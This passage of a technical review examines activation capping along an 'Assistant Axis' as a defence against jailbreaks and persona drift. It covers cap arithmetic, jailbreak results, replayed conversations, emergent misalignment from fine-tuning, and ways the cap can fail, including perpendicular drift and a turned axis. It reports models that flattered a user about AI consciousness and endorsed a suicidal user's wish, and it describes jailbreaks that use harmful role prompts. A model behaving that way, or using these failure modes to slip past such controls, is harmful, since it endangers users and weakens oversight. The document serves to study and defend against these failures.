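This does not mean that capping always requires several layers. Meek and colleagues applied their upper limit at just one layer of Qwen3.5-27B, layer 35, and only while the model was writing out its reasoning. They had noticed that projections along the cheating direction were especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. Clipping a brief spike may be easier than maintaining a character throughout an answer, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the difference in layers.

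Later layers also spread the effect of the cap beyond the axis. For example, a later layer might subtract the first component of the activation from the second. Without the cap, it turns (1, 4) into (1, 3). With the cap, it receives (2, 4) and outputs (2, 2). The cap changed only the first component, but the second is now 2 instead of 3. Ten layers follow the capped block in Qwen and eight in Llama, and all of them can respond to the correction in this way. Attention also carries the correction to later tokens. If the correction changes which word the model picks, that word becomes part of the text the model continues from.

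These indirect effects allow a shift along one direction to turn a harmful answer into a refusal or harmless advice. The formula guarantees the projection at the capped layer, but the change in behaviour depends entirely on how the later layers' weights, which are not part of the formula, use the component that the cap has raised.

### A floor on the angle

A floor can also apply to the angle between the activation and the direction. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) uses such a floor while training an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour. One such model switches to French when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Training pulls activations towards a direction for the hidden behaviour. If it pulls too hard, the model answers in French instead of explaining in English that it sometimes switches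 language. The floor counters this along a second direction, s, which separates describing a behaviour in coherent English from acting it out.

It takes the form of a penalty that training tries to reduce:

penalty = average over layers of max(0, τ_ℓ − cos(h_ℓ, s_ℓ))

The subscript ℓ marks the layer. Like the cap's correction, the penalty is zero above the threshold and grows with the shortfall below it. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that, unlike the method of Lu and colleagues, theirs applies the floor during training and uses cosine similarity instead of the projection. They also subtract an average activation from h before measuring the cosine, so the angle reflects how h differs from a typical activation.

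They used two labelled groups of answers to set each threshold halfway between the highest value for answers in French and the lowest value for descriptions in English. The groups did not overlap at any layer, though the English group contained only 18 answers. This method requires examples of the failure, whereas a percentile requires only a broad pool. It also does not guarantee the best threshold. When they tried an ordinary projection floor on a running model, with s scaled to unit length, nearly all the successful reports came from thresholds 1.5 times the calibrated ones.

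The cosine is the projection divided by the length of the activation, so an activation can meet a floor on one and fall below a floor on the other. The capped activation (2, 4) from the earlier example has a cosine of 0.45 with v. If the perpendicular component grows to give (2, 20), the projection is still 2, but the cosine drops to 0.10. This activation meets a projection floor of 2 but not a cosine floor of 0.45. The activation (1, 1) meets the cosine floor but not the projection floor, because its cosine is 0.71 and its projection is only 1.

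If q is the length of the part of h perpendicular to v, a cosine floor of c, with c between 0 and 1, amounts to the condition

⟨h, v⟩ ≥ q · c / √(1 − c²)

With c = 0.45, the required projection is about half of q, so it is 2 for (2, 4) and 10 for (2, 20). A cosine floor therefore works like a projection floor whose threshold rises with the size of everything else in the activation. This is convenient across layers, because activations and their raw projections grow with depth. It could also detect a case in which the Assistant's component stays the same size while another character's component grows.

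Some evidence suggests that an activation's angle is a better measure of what it represents than its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models. The classifiers did almost as well when the researchers scaled every activation to the same length, but little better than chance when given only the length. This makes sense because transformer layers rescale activations before processing them. It is not yet known whether the finding also holds for something as complex as a persona.

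The length of the activations still affects how much an intervention degrades a model. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept, letting their length grow by 20% instead of holding it fixed cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, with little change in the intended effect. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A projection cap usually allows some growth too. In the toy example, the length rises from 4.12 to 4.47, or about 8%.

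A penalty on the angle also gives up the cap's guarantee that the component perpendicular to the chosen direction stays unchanged. Training can satisfy the penalty by strengthening the component along that direction, as the cap does, or by weakening everything else. If the first coordinate lies along the chosen direction, moving from (1, 4) to (1, 2) raises the cosine as much as moving to (2, 4), but it halves the perpendicular component.

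## What capping has been shown to do

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured how often it prevented harmful answers to jailbreaks and replayed a few longer conversations in which the uncapped models had behaved badly.

### The jailbreak test

The main test used the same 1,100 pairs of system prompts and questions as the steering experiments. The pairs come from a 2023 dataset by Shah and others and cover 44 categories of harm. One pair casts the model as an embittered tutor and asks how it advises students who are frustrated with academia, inviting it to recommend cheating. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each answer was harmful. Its verdicts matched a human evaluator's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

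The researchers tested for side effects with 541 problems from IFEval (following instructions), 1,400 from MMLU Pro (general knowledge), 1,000 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 171 from EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence).

Lu and colleagues report that they could cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance. Anthropic, summarising the same work, puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The rates for each model in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, support the lower figure:

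| Model | Harmful answers without cap | With cap | Relative reduction | Rate that a 60% reduction would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% | 51% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% | 26% |

"About half" is therefore the safer description. On either figure, these jailbreaks still work on the capped models between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. Without a jailbreak, the same models gave harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time, so the cap is far from restoring their normal behaviour.

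Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings and measured the final result on the same prompts. They report scores for the best combination of threshold and layers, and describe no separate prompts held back for a final check. Picking the best of many noisy results makes the chosen setting look better than it is, though probably not by much here. With 1,100 independent prompts, a rate of 41% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the best-scoring of 300 equally good settings would look about four points better than its true rate. The observed drops are much larger, at 42 and 32 points.

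A more important limitation is that all the prompts come from one dataset and assign the model a harmful character, which is the situation the axis describes best. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the cap works against jailbreaks that use no character, or against an attacker who knows about the cap and adjusts the prompts to get round it.

The capability results are good evidence that the cap does no serious damage to the abilities tested, but only weak evidence that it improves them. *Assistants That Assist Consistently* compares settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. The individual scores it gives are reassuring: Qwen rose from 81% to 83% on GSM8K, and Llama from 83.1% to 84.1% on EQ-Bench. But a two-point change on 1,000 problems is close to what chance alone can produce, and the selection favoured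 settings that happened to score well.

### Replayed conversations

The jailbreak test covers single answers. To test the cap over longer exchanges, Lu and colleagues took conversations in which a person or another model had played the user, and resent the user messages with the cap on.

In the insider-trading conversation, capped Qwen was still willing to play the broker, but it pointed the user to ethical alternatives or refused. Its projection no longer fell at the start. The researchers measured projections at the middle layer, but the cap acts only on later layers, which cannot affect earlier ones for the same token. The cap can therefore affect the middle layer only by changing the words that the model writes and then reads again. So the projection must have stayed up because the text itself had become more typical of the Assistant.

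A second conversation concerned AI consciousness. Without the cap, Qwen began by hedging, but the user kept pressing and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen eventually told the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the cap, it discussed consciousness in more measured terms and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Lu and colleagues object to the uncapped answers because these seemed to come from flattery rather than real consideration of the question. They do not think a model should flatly deny the possibility of AI experience.

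The other two conversations involved users in distress. In one, a user confided in Qwen about a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The capped version still offered emotional support but encouraged contact with others. In the other, Llama began to claim a special relationship with the user, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model treated the messages as signs of serious distress. *Assistants That Assist Consistently* quotes a capped reply to a suicidal message that begins by acknowledging "a very difficult and painful time". Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped answers were the best possible response to someone at risk.

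These are case studies, so they don't show how often capping works. The researchers picked conversations that had gone wrong, and a model that samples its words at random might do better on a second attempt even without a cap. The user's messages were also fixed, so the simulated user never reacted to the capped answers. A real user might respond to gentle disagreement by calming down or by pushing harder. The cap was on from the first message, so the replays don't show whether it can rescue a conversation that already contains many pages of drifted text. Measuring a success rate would require running many conversations with and without the cap, with a user who responds to the model's answers.

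### Related tests by other groups

The closest thing to an independent replication uses other directions. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, worked with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They found one direction that separates honest from dishonest answers and another that separates compassionate from dismissive ones. Like the cap, their two new methods change only tokens whose projection is too low. One method moves those tokens to a target well inside the good range. The other reflects them across the threshold m:

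h ← h + 2α(m − ⟨h, v⟩)v, if ⟨h, v⟩ < m

Here v has length 1 and α sets the strength. With α = ½ the rule is activation capping with a threshold of m. With α = 1 it is a full reflection. If m is 2 and v is (1, 0), full reflection moves the activation (1, 4) to (3, 4) and the badly drifted (−3, 4) to (7, 4). Capping would move both to (2, 4).

Herbster and colleagues used system prompts to tell models to deflect questions about their own mistakes, such as a security flaw missed in a code review, or to dismiss users' feelings. On Llama, the two threshold methods and ordinary steering, at their best settings, raised honesty to 62–77 and compassion to 71–78 on a 100-point scale, while the text stayed mostly coherent. Ordinary steering harmed general ability the most and made the model repeat itself in longer conversations. The threshold methods caused much less repetition, although one of them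 still somewhat reduced Llama's general ability when used for honesty.

This supports the cap's premise that a correction should apply only where it is needed. Unlike the cap, these interventions worked at a single layer, probably because they overshoot the threshold, so later layers can partly undo the correction before the activation crosses back over it.

*ContextEcho* reports a less encouraging test on the Assistant Axis itself. It gave Qwen 3 32B part of a long coding session, then asked it questions such as what its favourite programming language was. Answers were scored from 0 to 3 for how well the model kept to the reserved manner of an assistant. Steering along the published axis at layer 32 brought the projection back up, but instead of recovering, the score fell by 0.24 as the steering got stronger.

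This result does not contradict the jailbreak test. The intervention was ordinary steering at one layer, with only three nonzero doses, and the researchers did not check whether it made the text less fluent. The score measures whether a model claims to have preferences, which is seldom dangerous. But the experiment shows that a model's projection can be normal while its behaviour still differs from the default Assistant's, even with unchanged weights.

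### Can a cap make a model more compliant?

The Assistant persona is helpful as well as cautious, so pushing a model towards it could in principle make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A villainous role is also a sign that a request may be harmful. If the push weakens the role's influence, a harmful question may look to the model like an ordinary request for advice.

Some of the steered answers that Lu and colleagues print fit this worry. When Qwen was cast as the leader of a human-trafficking ring and asked how it finds targets, its steered answer was mostly bland advice on recruiting staff, but it still mentioned identifying people who might be vulnerable. Llama, cast as a scientist who rejects contrary evidence, dropped the character's boasts about cherry-picking under steering but still set out steps for obtaining the desired result. Both unsteered answers were worse,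 so these examples show incomplete protection rather than an increase in harm.

The overall rates do not show whether the cap made some answers worse. Without the cap, about 385 of Llama's 1,100 answers were not harmful. The cap reduced the number of harmful answers by about 350, which could mean that 350 answers improved and none got worse, or that 400 improved and 50 got worse. A web page called *assistant vector* reports cases in which a capped model complied with harmful requests that the uncapped model had refused, but these anecdotes do not show how often this happens. A proper test would be to collect requests that the uncapped model reliably refuses and count how many the capped model answers.

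### Harmless characters and creative voice

Another objection is that the cap suppresses much that is worth keeping, since it affects a comic narrator or a warm confidant as well as a villain. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as one to make a text "rougher, more ironic", were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so a cap would intervene just when a writer had asked for something distinctive.

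The steering experiments give this objection some support. When Lu and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant, the model described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded. The base version of Gemma became less likely to call itself energetic, outgoing or enthusiastic. In Qwen, the traits that point away from the Assistant include "dramatic" and "subversive". These results come from steered base models and trait directions, so they indicate which qualities a cap might reduce, but not by how much.

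Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that the cap might weaken such "soft skills", and Llama's score did not drop. This answers only part of the objection, because EQ-Bench mainly tests whether a model can judge what the characters in a dialogue are feeling, and a model can do that well while writing in a flat voice. IFEval includes requests for poems and stories, but it scores the answers only on checkable instructions, such as a minimum length, and not on how well they are written. The replayed conversations are slightly better evidence, since capped Qwen still played a broker and comforted a distressed user.

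In a fair test, people would compare capped and uncapped fiction, role-play and emotional support without knowing which was which. If capping turned out to reduce warmth, the compassion results of Herbster and colleagues suggest adding a second floor for that trait as one remedy. Until someone runs such a test, a cap looks easier to justify for a coding tool or a customer-service assistant than for a creative-writing product.

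### Reminders in the prompt

A much simpler way to counter drift is to add text to the conversation that reminds the model of its role. This needs no access to the model's activations, so it also works with closed models. *ContextEcho* inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens into long coding sessions. The exchange told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and demonstrated a terse answer to a request for a command. Claude Sonnet 5 then scored 2.91 out of 3 for assistant-like manner, compared with 1.54 without the exchange. The effect was still strong about a hundred messages later. The score was slightly higher, at 2.99, when the same instructions appeared both before the session and just before the question, without the demonstration.

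Part of this gain has nothing to do with the persona. Exchanges in the same format about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any short, orderly interruption seems to help. The test is also partly circular, because the reminder says that the model has no preferences and several questions are about its preferences. A high score therefore partly shows that the model can follow a direct instruction on the point the judge is scoring.

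A model can also drift the other way, gradually abandoning a character it is supposed to keep. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Without intervention, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale. Repeating the full description of the character slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and brief reminders slowed it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method, in which a second model compared recent behaviour with the target and wrote a specific correction, slowed the decline by 87%, but no method stopped it. A cap on the Assistant Axis would probably worsen this drift, because it pushes every character towards the default.

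Leins and colleagues also compared reminders sent on a fixed schedule with reminders sent only after drift passed a threshold. Waiting for the threshold gave no consistent advantage, perhaps because such a trigger can respond only after drift has happened. A cap has less of this problem because it checks every token before the model finishes computing the next one, whereas the monitor in this study checked only every fourth turn.

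The percentages from these studies are not comparable with the halving of harmful answers, because they measure different behaviour in different models. A direct comparison would require testing reminders and a cap on the same conversations. For ordinary drift in a closed model, a reminder is the obvious first choice. A cap has an advantage against jailbreaks because the user cannot argue with it or tell the model to ignore it. Neither study tested its reminders against users who were trying to do that.

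### Untested models and users

Lu and colleagues tested the cap only on dense models, which use every weight to process every token. Many newer systems are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The tests also did not cover long reasoning before an answer. Qwen can do this, but the researchers switched off its thinking mode. They call for repeating the work on mixture-of-experts, reasoning and frontier models, and for a study with human users. They also doubt that a single straight direction captures everything about the Assistant.

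The most important gap in the evidence is whether a stored axis still works after fine-tuning, since all the capping results come from models with the same weights that the researchers used to measure the axis. In a related and encouraging result, Herbster and colleagues took an honesty direction from an aligned model, applied it to a model with emergent misalignment, and found that it restored honesty. That direction evidently remained useful after harmful fine-tuning, but honesty is a narrower trait than the whole default persona, and the test did not involve the Assistant Axis.

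## Displacement and reorganisation

In a test by Herbster and colleagues, a stored honesty direction still worked after harmful fine-tuning. Whether a stored Assistant Axis would also work depends on what the fine-tuning changes inside the model. It might cause a displacement, in which the activations move but the axis keeps its direction and its effect on behaviour. Or it might cause a reorganisation, in which the stored direction can no longer separate the personas or influence behaviour as it did when researchers measured it. A long conversation could in principle cause either one without changing the weights.

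### Five changes

In the table, v is the stored axis scaled to length 1, τ is the threshold, h is an activation before the change and h′ is the corresponding activation afterwards. The cap "fires" when it raises a projection that is below τ.

| Change | Formula | Does the cap fire? | Does it restore behaviour? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state moves down the axis | h′ = h − s·v, with s > 0 | Yes, once the projection is below τ | Largely, if nothing else has changed | Displacement |
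| The state moves perpendicular to the axis | h′ = h + w, with ⟨w, v⟩ = 0 | No, if the projection was above τ | No | Displacement |
| All personas shift together | h′ = h + t, with the same t for every persona | Too often or too seldom | Not reliably, until someone resets τ | Displacement |
| The axis turns | v′ = v·cos θ + u·sin θ, with u a unit vector perpendicular to v | Sometimes, but on the wrong activations | In part, less as θ grows | Reorganisation |
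| Later layers respond differently | F(h) becomes F′(h), with h unchanged | Exactly as before | Not reliably, and it may do harm | Reorganisation |

In a two-dimensional example, the axis is v = (1, 0), the cap's threshold is τ = 2 and a normal activation is (2.5, 1). If the state moves down the axis to (0.5, 1), the cap returns it to (2, 1), close to where it began. Lu and colleagues designed the cap for this case. If the state moves to (2.5, −3) instead, its projection is still 2.5 and the cap does nothing. This is still a displacement, because the axis points the right way and steering along it still works. A jailbreak probably combines both movements, since playing a villain lowers the projection and also adds the villain's own traits. That would help to explain why the capped models still gave harmful answers to a third or more of the jailbreak prompts.

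A shared shift is easy to overlook because the axis is a difference between averages. If every persona moves by t, the new axis is (d + t) minus the mean of the (r + t), and t cancels. Anyone who measured the axis again would get a cosine similarity of 1 with the old one and might conclude that the cap was still safe to use. Suppose the threshold τ is 2, the default state projects to 2.5 and a pirate projects to 0.5. A shared shift of +2 along the axis puts the pirate at 2.5, where the cap no longer fires. A shift of −2 puts the default state at 0.5 and the pirate at −1.5, so the cap constantly raises both to 2. If the later layers have adapted to the lower values, 2 is well above the new normal and may produce an exaggerated Assistant. Correcting the threshold takes little work. Projecting a fresh pool of answers onto the old axis v shows how far the personas have shifted along it, and the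 threshold can then be moved to τ + ⟨t, v⟩.

The last change in the table does not alter the activations at the capped layer when the text is fixed. F stands for everything the later layers compute from the activation, including what they read from earlier tokens. Suppose a score for refusing harmful requests equals the first coordinate of h, so that raising the projection by 1 raises the score by 1. If training changes the later layers so that the score equals the second coordinate, the same push has no effect on refusal. If the score becomes the negative of the first coordinate, the cap makes the model less likely to refuse. Measuring the axis again on the same text would not reveal the change, so researchers would have to steer with the axis and observe the effect. When the model writes the text itself, the change may affect the activations indirectly, because different later layers produce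 different words, which the model then reads.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, give this possibility a precise form. In many current models, the MLP in each layer computes

MLP(h) = W_d·m, where m = φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h)

The matrices W_g and W_u read from the activation h, φ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and W_d writes the result, m, back to the residual stream. If fine-tuning changes W_d by ΔW_d, the output changes by (ΔW_d)·m even when h stays the same. Adjusting h before the MLP cannot in general reproduce that term.

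Adjusting the activation after the layer works better but still has limits. In a one-dimensional example adapted from theirs, a layer outputs x + F(x), where F keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Inputs of 1 and −1 give 2 and −1. Suppose fine-tuning deletes the F term, so the outputs become 1 and −1. Multiplying both outputs by a fixed number cannot restore the original pair, because only the first needs doubling. A floor of 2 restores the first output but also raises the second from −1 to 2.

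Adila and colleagues trained corrections that were applied after each layer, and these came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, averaged over tasks and models. Interventions on activations can therefore reproduce most of fine-tuning's effect on task performance. However, these corrections were trained for that purpose and could depend on the whole activation, whereas a cap can only add more of one fixed vector.

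### A turned axis in numbers

Suppose training rotates the axis by 60 degrees, from v = (1, 0) to v′ = (0.5, 0.866), but the cap still uses v with τ = 2. The activation (2.5, −3) has a projection of 2.5 on the old axis, so the cap leaves it unchanged. Its projection on the new axis is 2.5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.866, or about −1.35, so the model is far from its default character by the current measure.

The cap also makes the reverse error, changing an activation that needed no correction. The activation (1, 3) has a projection of 1 on v, so the cap raises it to (2, 3), even though its projection on v′ was already about 3.10.

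Even when the cap fires on an activation that needs correcting, only part of the push acts along the new axis. A push of size d along v moves the state only d·cos θ along v′. The activation (1, −3), for example, has a projection of about −2.10 on v′. The cap moves it by 1, to (2, −3), which raises the projection by 0.5, to about −1.60. Raising the projection to 2 would take a total push of about 8.2 along v. Most of that push would be wasted, because a push of d also moves the state d·sin θ at right angles to v′, which is 0.87d here. If θ is more than 90 degrees, cos θ is negative and each correction moves the model further from its current Assistant.

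A small turn can still matter if the activation extends a long way in the direction towards which the axis has turned. For an activation exactly at the threshold, with a component q along u, the projection on the new axis is

⟨h, v′⟩ = τ·cos θ + q·sin θ

With θ = 10 degrees, cos θ is 0.98, so almost all of each push from the cap still acts along v′. But if q is −10, the projection on v′ is only about 0.23 instead of 2. A high cosine similarity between the old and new axes therefore guarantees that a push will still work roughly as intended, provided the new axis is the one that affects behaviour, but not that the cap will fire at the right moments, which depends on how widely activations spread along u.

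The cap uses the same vector to detect drift and to correct it, but the best vector for one may not be the best for the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three open models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared directions ranging from the plain difference between two group averages to a version adjusted for the variance within each group. For example, if the averages differ by (1, 1), and activations within each group have a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, the best detector is proportional to (0.25, 1). It relies less on the noisy first coordinate and lies 31 degrees from the plain difference.

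Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference between averages than the best direction for detection was. They compared all the directions at the same level of disruption to unrelated text, so no direction could score better just because it was applied more strongly. The Assistant Axis is also a plain difference between averages, so on this evidence it should suit correction better than detection. A cap could use one vector to detect drift and another to correct it.

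Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Detectors kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. Models from two developers differ much more than a model usually does before and after fine-tuning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an old axis will continue to control personas just because it can still tell them apart.

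### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on a stored axis has three premises: the cap acts directly only on the stored component, behaviour can change while that component stays above τ, and such changes occur in real models. If all three hold, a cap can leave some real changes in behaviour uncorrected, but the premises don't establish how many.

The cap directly changes only the component along the stored direction v, because its formula adds only multiples of v. Any wider effects come from later layers.

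A floor on the projection excludes the activations on one side of a flat boundary. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, that leaves 4,999 perpendicular directions in which an activation can move any distance without triggering the cap. Such movement can still be harmful because behaviour does not depend only on the projection. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the angel and the demon lie about equally far from the Assistant but differ in how often they cause harm.

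Harmful fine-tuning can produce a similar mismatch. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow harmful datasets. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. If calling oneself an AI assistant contributes much to the projection, a model of the second type could stay well within the cap's limit and still do harm. However, these tests measured behaviour and do not establish where the activations lay.

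So far there is only indirect evidence on whether such changes occur in real models. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the cosine between the overall movement of the activations and their misaligned-persona direction ranged from +0.17 to −0.10 on their main set of texts, so at most about 3% of the movement's squared length lay along that direction. But their direction is not the Assistant Axis, and much of the remaining movement may reflect the coding task rather than a change of character. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) report a more direct parallel in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They edited models' weights to suppress the refusal direction, and refusal returned after fine-tuning even though the edit stayed almost intact.

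Reorganisation can happen without any change to the weights. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. On new questions, false answers then projected further towards the "true" end than true answers. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way.

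These directions might only have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore included opposite-day examples when they fitted a second direction for truth, so that the instruction to answer in reverse would not affect it. They replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness, and another in which the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Answers to general science questions mostly kept their places along the direction, but answers on the topic of the conversation switched ends. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth with the side the model was playing. Stories presented openly as science fiction caused much less change.

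In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues steered the model just before it answered, along a direction that normally made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its usual effect. The reversal is the last change in the table, or close to it, and it occurred with fixed weights. The later layers are nonlinear and also attend to earlier tokens, so the effect of steering can depend on the rest of the context.

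These results suggest that a direction's meaning can change even when the weights stay the same. However, they concern truth and ethics in a handful of conversations, not the Assistant Axis. The replays by Lu and colleagues are mild evidence that the axis is more stable, because the cap improved behaviour even in a long conversation about consciousness, although that conversation was not already full of drifted answers.

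Persona directions also appear to survive a great deal of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, taken from early in pretraining, still steer the finished model after post-training. Later fine-tuning usually changes a model far less, so complete reorganisation should not be the default expectation. However, steering can work even when a direction has changed considerably. If the direction has turned by 60 degrees, steering along the old one still has half the effect along the new one, and a researcher can compensate by steering more strongly. A cap tolerates less change because its threshold is fixed and it uses the direction to detect drift as well as to correct it.

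Harmful fine-tuning might also blur the personas together, which would shorten the axis whether or not it turned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this kind of blurring from a simple shift of the Assistant towards harmful characters, and proposes an experiment to tell them apart. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in each of many personas as it did before. If the Assistant still became harmful while the personas stayed distinct, displacement would be the better explanation. A simpler experiment would test the cap itself by running it on a misaligned fine-tuned model and counting the harmful answers whose projections never fell below τ.

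### Overlapping directions and many layers

One reply to the argument is that persona directions overlap, so limiting movement along one may also limit movement along others. Suppose a harmful character's direction has a cosine of −0.2 with the Assistant Axis. Moving an activation 10 units in that direction lowers its projection on the axis by 2. If it started at the threshold, it is now 2 below it, and the cap is applied. Because the threshold is close to the Assistant's average projection, many activations can fall only slightly before reaching it, so even a modest overlap may trigger a correction.

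The correction itself, however, is small. Adding 2 units along the axis undoes only 0.4 units (2 × 0.2) of the original 10-unit movement towards the harmful character. In general, for an activation that starts at the threshold, the cap directly undoes a share of the movement equal to the square of the cosine, which is 4% here. The cosine would have to reach about 0.71 for the cap to undo half.

Through its effects on later layers, a push along the Assistant Axis may also restrain a harmful trait that has no overlap with the axis. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one refusal direction from a model's activations can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are exactly perpendicular. But the same study also found several refusal directions that barely influenced one another in this way and could each affect refusal. If personas work similarly,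 the cap will affect only some routes to harmful behaviour. This indirect effect also requires the cap to fire, so it does not occur when a movement leaves the projection above τ.

Capping many layers at once also helps against self-repair, in which later components compensate for earlier ones that have been disabled (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026). In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering a model towards happiness at one layer faded within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour, while the effect of steering across a range of layers lasted to the output. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also attributes the complete failure of one single-layer intervention to compensation by later layers. It adds that a model may hold the same information in several places, so changing one copy may not change the answer.

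A block of caps counters self-repair and also offers some protection if the axis has turned at only a few of the capped layers. The stored axes differ slightly from layer to layer, so the cap at the next layer may partly detect a movement perpendicular to the previous layer's axis. This protection is narrow because each cap checks only one component of the activations. If fine-tuning moves the activations perpendicular to the axis at all eight capped layers in Qwen, none of the caps will fire. The caps also cannot prevent changes in how the ten layers after the block respond.

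### Admissions about linearity and the weights

Lu and colleagues call the assumption that the Assistant persona corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed", because a model may represent some information nonlinearly. They also think some aspects of the persona are probably encoded in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

If the persona is nonlinear, the cap can miss changes even in the original model. The Assistant's activations might fill a rounded region instead of everything beyond a flat boundary. An activation could then leave that region sideways, or by going too far along the axis, and still meet the cap's minimum projection. The axis, computed by subtracting averages, would still usefully summarise how the Assistant differs from the average role, but a high projection would not show that the model was in its usual character.

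The activations may indicate that the model is speaking as the Assistant, but the weights determine how the Assistant responds to requests for medical advice or code. Fine-tuning could make those responses harmful without changing the activations that mark the Assistant persona. The cap would then hold the model in its default persona, as designed, but would not prevent the harmful answers.

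## What fine-tuning does to the axis

Harmful fine-tuning can weaken the activity that marks a model's usual character. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found features of misaligned personas that became more active after training on bad advice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell the most.

Several of these features respond to practical advice, explanations or the opening of an answer. The one that fell furthest, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is normally most active on the marker that begins each of the model's replies. Adding it back at every token brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherent answers below 1%. Restoring other helpful features also reduced misalignment but made the text less coherent.

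Suppressing the assistant feature made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", much like answers from the far end of the Assistant Axis. Many of the helpful features could do little to make a healthy model misbehave, whereas the misaligned-persona features could make behaviour better or worse. OpenAI infers that the misaligned features cause bad behaviour and the helpful ones protect against it.

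This looks like a shift down the axis. The features come from an autoencoder that OpenAI fitted to GPT-4o before post-training, and they still controlled behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. But OpenAI steered with a fixed and fairly large push, 40% of a typical activation's length, and tested single features rather than the Assistant Axis.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field, then compared the copies to cancel out changes caused by the field alone. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Steering with a single feature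 could make an aligned model misbehave or bring a misaligned one close to normal.

But most of the features that changed a lot had no obvious connection with alignment. The size of a feature's change also didn't predict how strongly it affected behaviour when Vetter and colleagues steered with it. The largest changes inside a fine-tuned model may therefore have little to do with its misbehaviour.

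Both studies also describe the fine-tuned model using features that researchers had found before fine-tuning. This can show whether an existing feature has become more or less active, but a new direction would appear only as scattered changes across many features. The method is therefore better at detecting shifts along existing directions than changes in the directions themselves.

### How much misaligned models have in common

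If different kinds of harmful training all moved a model along one direction, a single stored direction could catch them all. Some evidence supports this. Drake and Eberstadt describe work by Soligo and others, who took a misalignment direction from a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned with a rank-1 adapter. Steering the original model along this direction could make it misbehave, and the researchers could also project the direction out of the fine-tuned model and two sibling models. Because the direction works in both the original and its fine-tuned relatives, the results suggest that fine-tuning moved the models within a shared geometry.

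Drake and Eberstadt found less agreement in Qwen2.5-32B. They derived a misaligned-persona direction from each of four datasets: insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Before comparing the directions, they rescaled the activation space so that coordinates in which activations always vary widely counted for less. The code and medical directions then had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Without the rescaling, the finance and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 instead of 0.04.

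Chance differences between training runs explain only part of this. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the training on insecure code with different random seeds, the resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so even runs with the same training setup differed by angles of roughly 33 to 41 degrees.

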